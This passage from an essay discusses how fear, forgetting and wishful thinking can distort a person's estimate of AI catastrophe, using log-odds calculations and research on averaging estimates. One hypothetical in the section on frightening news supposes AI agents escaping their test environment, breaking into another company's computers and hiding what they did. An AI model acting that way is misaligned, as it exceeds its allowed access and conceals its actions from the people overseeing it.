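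Several people replied that this described them. One said the advice would have helped them enormously when they were living that way. They had apparently become less afraid since then, but still thought AI might kill everyone.

Others said that Val had generalised from his own mind to everyone else's. Two of them said they felt nothing like the fear he described and still believed that highly capable AI would probably wipe out humanity. Another objected that the argument could be used against anything a person cared about. If a baseball fan's denial that he is addicted to his team is taken as proof of the addiction, nothing he says can count in his favour. That is a fair criticism of any claim that a belief *must* come from distress, and it applies to the reader too. If she treats every argument for a high estimate as a symptom, she won't find out whether any of them is good.

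One commenter worried instead that they weren't frightened enough. They thought their lack of strong emotion about AI might mean they were lying to themselves about believing in the danger. They tried picturing the catastrophe to see whether they would panic or catch themselves pretending, and felt something closer to calm, meditative sadness. They decided that a danger that wouldn't arrive within minutes shouldn't set off the body's emergency response.

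This seems right to me. Fear depends on how close a danger feels as well as how probable it is, so a person can sincerely give a high estimate and still sleep soundly. The reader doesn't have to be frightened again to show that she believes her 20%. The same commenter suspected that others on the forum were coming to expect powerful AI sooner without enough evidence, and thought panic might be muddling their thinking.

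Val (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, made the case more cautiously. He accepted that the danger was real and said he wasn't sure his explanation was correct. His parents had lived through a series of predicted disasters, and his father thought that people who can't face their own deaths treat plausible problems as the end of the world. Val proposed that if the situation in 2028 felt much as it did when he was writing, people should consider whether distress was making the danger seem worse than it was.

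The replies showed how hard such a test is to design. One person objected that most forecasters on the forum did not expect anything terrible by 2028, so a quiet 2028 would hardly be evidence against their forecasts. Another pointed out that slow progress would be evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but not much evidence about how dangerous it would be. The reader's question covers the whole period to 2100, so a five-year delay would barely change the answer.

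Val clarified that he was asking what people would observe if the focus on doom came from distress instead of an accurate view of the danger. One commenter suggested comparing how emotionally gripping a topic is with how much it matters for reducing the risk. The commenter argued that predictions of when powerful AI will arrive are gripping but matter less than their popularity suggests. Technical research on how AI systems work internally matters a good deal but frightens almost nobody. A community driven by distress would therefore probably spend too much time predicting arrival dates.

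This commenter thought that most people in AI safety were engaging emotionally and a minority strategically. That was an impression, not a count, and to test it the two sides would first have to agree on how much each topic matters. People might also discuss dates because dates are easy to bet on. Even a successful test would only describe what a community talks about, and an individual's doom estimate could still be too high or too low.

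High estimates can also be comforting. One reply to Val described people who use the approaching end of the world as an excuse not to pay their bills or wash their dishes. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by a parent who thinks catastrophe very likely, describes a temptation to raise one's estimate because certainty is easier to bear than doubt. Someone who has already given up hope will also be less disappointed by further bad news.

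The wish for relief can therefore push a doom estimate up as well as down. The reader may have said 50% partly because it let her stop thinking about the question. The guide also says that depression seems to make all of a person's predictions darker, though its writer has good reason to defend gloomy predictions, and it recommends trying hard to stay calibrated while depressed.

### Four causes of the fall

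The reader's estimate could have fallen from 50% to 20% because her fear faded, because she learned something new, because she forgot something she had known, or because she wanted relief. Several of these may have happened at once. She should keep any part of the drop that came from new evidence and, if fear had inflated her estimate, any part that came from the fear fading. Forgetting a good argument or wanting to feel better gives her no reason to lower her estimate.

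In her case, new evidence can't explain much of the change in her estimate. She read little during the month, and a month without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the risk is lower. If a 50% risk were spread evenly over the years until 2100, each month would account for less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Forgetting is harder to rule out. On her worst night, she may have had a good reply to the claim that companies will simply switch off a dangerous AI. A month later, she might remember the claim but not her reply. She wouldn't notice that she had forgotten anything, because the reassuring claim would seem more convincing than before.

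Working in odds makes it easier to see how the causes might combine. Together, the four causes must have divided her odds of catastrophe by four. The table shows a made-up example of how they could have done so.

| Cause | Divides her odds by | Estimate afterwards | Should she keep the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading fear | 2 | 33% | Yes |
| New evidence | 1 (no effect) | 33% | There is none |
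| Forgotten evidence | 1.5 | 25% | No |
| Wish for relief | 1.33 | 20% | No |

In this example, she was right to lower her estimate, but she lowered it past 33%, which would have been her best estimate. She can't observe these amounts directly, but she can ask how large the first one is likely to be.

### How much of the fall fear could explain

Percentage points are awkward for this calculation, because a fall of 30 points from 50% is possible and a fall of 30 points from 10% is not. *Log-odds* avoid the problem. For a probability p, they are

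ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a probability of 50% is 0, 20% is −1.39, and 5% is −2.94. Each piece of evidence adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the starting point, and we can treat fear the same way.

The averages from the meta-analysis of fear and risk correspond to gaps of about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations between frightened people and calmer ones. To apply them to doom estimates, we have to assume a size for one standard deviation, and we use 1.5 log-odds units. If a group's estimates followed a bell curve on this scale, centred on 20%, about two-thirds of its members would answer between 5% and 53%, which seems plausible for such a disputed question.

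Fear would then add between 0.45 and 1.05 units. Taking that away from the reader's 50% leaves

1 / (1 + e^0.45) ≈ 39%

for the smaller effect and

1 / (1 + e^1.05) ≈ 26%

for the larger one. So fading fear could plausibly have brought her estimate down to somewhere between 26% and 39%. That is a bigger fall than the earlier calculation in percentage points suggested, because 1.5 log-odds units cover more than 20 points in the middle of the scale.

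Her estimate of 20% is a little below this range. Fading fear alone could account for it only if the effect were 0.92 standard deviations, about a third larger than the top of the range of effect sizes. That is possible for one person after a very bad week. But the top of that range comes from comparing patients with healthy people, and most of the other averages are nearer the bottom.

Fear alone would explain a fall to 5% only if its effect were almost two standard deviations, nearly three times the top of the range. After she removed the largest effect of fear considered here, her odds would still be almost seven times the odds at 5%, and after she removed the smallest, about twelve times. Strong new evidence might justify the rest of the fall. Without it, she should suspect that she has forgotten something or is comforting herself.

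The result depends on the assumed standard deviation. If it is 1 unit instead of 1.5, removing fear would bring her estimate to between 33% and 43%. If it is 2 units, the range is 20% to 35%, so removing fear still wouldn't account for an estimate as low as 5%.

The same calculation applies to someone who gives a low estimate when calm. If her brother would normally say 5%, fear might raise his answer to between 8% and 13%. An answer of 13% would be more than double his usual estimate, but a friend who heard it might not guess that he was afraid.

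### When the news is frightening and informative

Alarming news about AI usually brings both fear and evidence. Suppose a company announces that some of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computers. Someone who estimated a 20% chance of doom a week earlier says 50% that night, and a month later is back to exactly 20%.

When he returned to his old estimate of 20%, he may have discarded the evidence along with his fear. Suppose such an incident is one and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. It should then have raised his estimate from 20% to 27%, and it should still do so a month later, when it no longer frightens him. His estimate of 50% on the night was 23 points too high, and his current estimate is seven points too low.

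The right adjustment may change as details come out. Perhaps the company had told the agents to attack computers as part of the test and failed to isolate them properly. That would be less worrying than if the agents had set out to escape for reasons of their own. It would also be reassuring if an engineer had noticed the attack within minutes. People often learn such details at about the same time as they calm down, so they can easily mistake the effect of calming down for the effect of the details, or the reverse. Other details could be more worrying, such as a discovery that the agents had hidden what they were doing.

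The brother could separate the effect of the incident from that of his distress by writing down how much the incident should change his estimate before he looks at the overall number. He could ask how much the same report would have surprised him if AI were going to turn out safe. His answer would still be a guess, but it would be about the incident rather than his state of mind.

### Signs of correction and signs of reassurance

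A lower estimate is more likely to be a correction if the reader became calm first, for a reason unconnected with AI. For example, a noisy neighbour might have moved out, letting her sleep properly for the first time in weeks, and a few days later she noticed that her estimate of 50% no longer seemed right. She had not been looking for a lower number, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation.

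The case is harder to judge if the unrelated cause made her happy as well as calm. If she had just fallen in love, happiness might be lowering her estimate, as happy news did in the 1983 experiments. Her estimate could then have fallen below the right figure even if she had no motive to reassure herself.

Going back over her reasons also counts in her favour, for example if she reopened the articles, restated the arguments in plain words, and can now say which one she had overrated. But she may have done this unfairly, demanding proof from every researcher who was worried and accepting a single sentence from one who wasn't. She can check by applying the test that removed an alarming argument to the comforting ones too. If she dismissed a pessimist because he had been wrong before, she should also look up the optimist's record.

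If her estimates of unrelated dangers fell at the same time, that suggests her general mood had changed. Suppose she had also told her friend that she expected a pandemic within five years and was afraid to fly, and both worries shrank during the same month without any news about viruses or aircraft to explain it. That would be good evidence that her mood affected her answers, though a cheerful mood could also have lowered them. If the other estimates had stayed the same, that wouldn't prove much, because some people with a specific fear overestimate only the dangers connected with it, and her fear was mostly about AI.

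Timing is one of the better signs that a lower estimate came from a wish for reassurance. If a woman's estimate fell in the week when she had to decide whether to have a child, and the lower number made the decision easier, she should be suspicious. But a sensible person would also think hard about the risk before such an important decision. The test is whether she would have accepted an equally good argument for a higher number.

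Another sign is that she stopped reading as soon as the answer became bearable. Perhaps she read two gloomy articles and one hopeful one, felt better, and stopped. She should ask whether she would have stopped there if the third article had been gloomy too. The case is harder if she had a good reason to stop. Her doctor may have told her not to read about AI at night, and the hopeful article happened to be the last one before bedtime. Stopping then protected her health, and she can correct the skewed sample by reading more in the morning.

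She should also notice how she reacts when someone questions her new estimate. If a friend offers a serious argument for a higher figure and she gets angry or changes the subject, she may be holding on to the low number for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Still, someone who has just recovered from a frightening month may not want to discuss extinction over lunch, however well she has thought it through. It would be stronger evidence if she refused to consider the argument even in writing, at a time she chose.

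In most real cases the signs will be mixed. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief is a cause for concern but does not justify giving the belief up. For example, if the reader slept better, reread half the articles and had a strong wish to stop worrying, she can't tell from this which estimate to discard, but she does have a reason to reread the other half.

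### Averaging the two estimates

If she can't decide between her estimates, she could average them. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested a version of this in 2009 by asking people to estimate the dates of historical events. Some participants then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging their two answers was more accurate than using the first alone, and the improvement was larger than for people who simply answered again. Averaging with another person's answer helped even more.

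The method works because two estimates can err in opposite directions, in which case averaging them cancels part of the error. Averaging the reader's 50% and 20% gives 35%, or 33% using log-odds. The 35% would be closer to the best-supported value than either of her estimates if that value were between 27.5% and 42.5%. If it were 10%, her calm estimate of 20% would be ten points too high and the average would be 25 points too high.

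Averaging does protect her against choosing the worse estimate. If she measures error as the squared distance from the best-supported value, the average of two different estimates always does better, on average, than a coin toss between them. In the example where the value is 10%, her estimates of 50% and 20% have squared errors of 1,600 and 100, with a mean of 850, while the squared error of their 35% average is 625. That is a good reason to average if she has no idea which estimate to prefer.

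However, she does have some idea, because the experiments suggest that fear pushed her first estimate upwards. Averaging the two estimates equally would keep half of that error, so it makes more sense to lower the first one by a plausible amount before averaging. If she assumes that fear doubled her odds, as in the earlier table, her 50% becomes 33%. Averaging that with 20% in log-odds gives about 26%.

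This calculation still assumes that the calm estimate deserves equal weight and that its errors differ at least partly from those of the first. She remembers saying 50%, which may have affected her second answer, and she had read the same few articles before giving both. Two estimates from one person are less informative than estimates from two people who have read different things.

Herzog and Hertwig's participants also had no stake in the dates they were guessing. The reader may find it much easier to think of reasons why her distressed estimate of 50% was wrong than why her calm estimate of 20% is. She could adapt their method by assuming, while calm, that the 20% is wrong and writing down why it might be too low as well as too high. If she then makes a third estimate before averaging, she will at least have considered whether calming down lowered her estimate too far.
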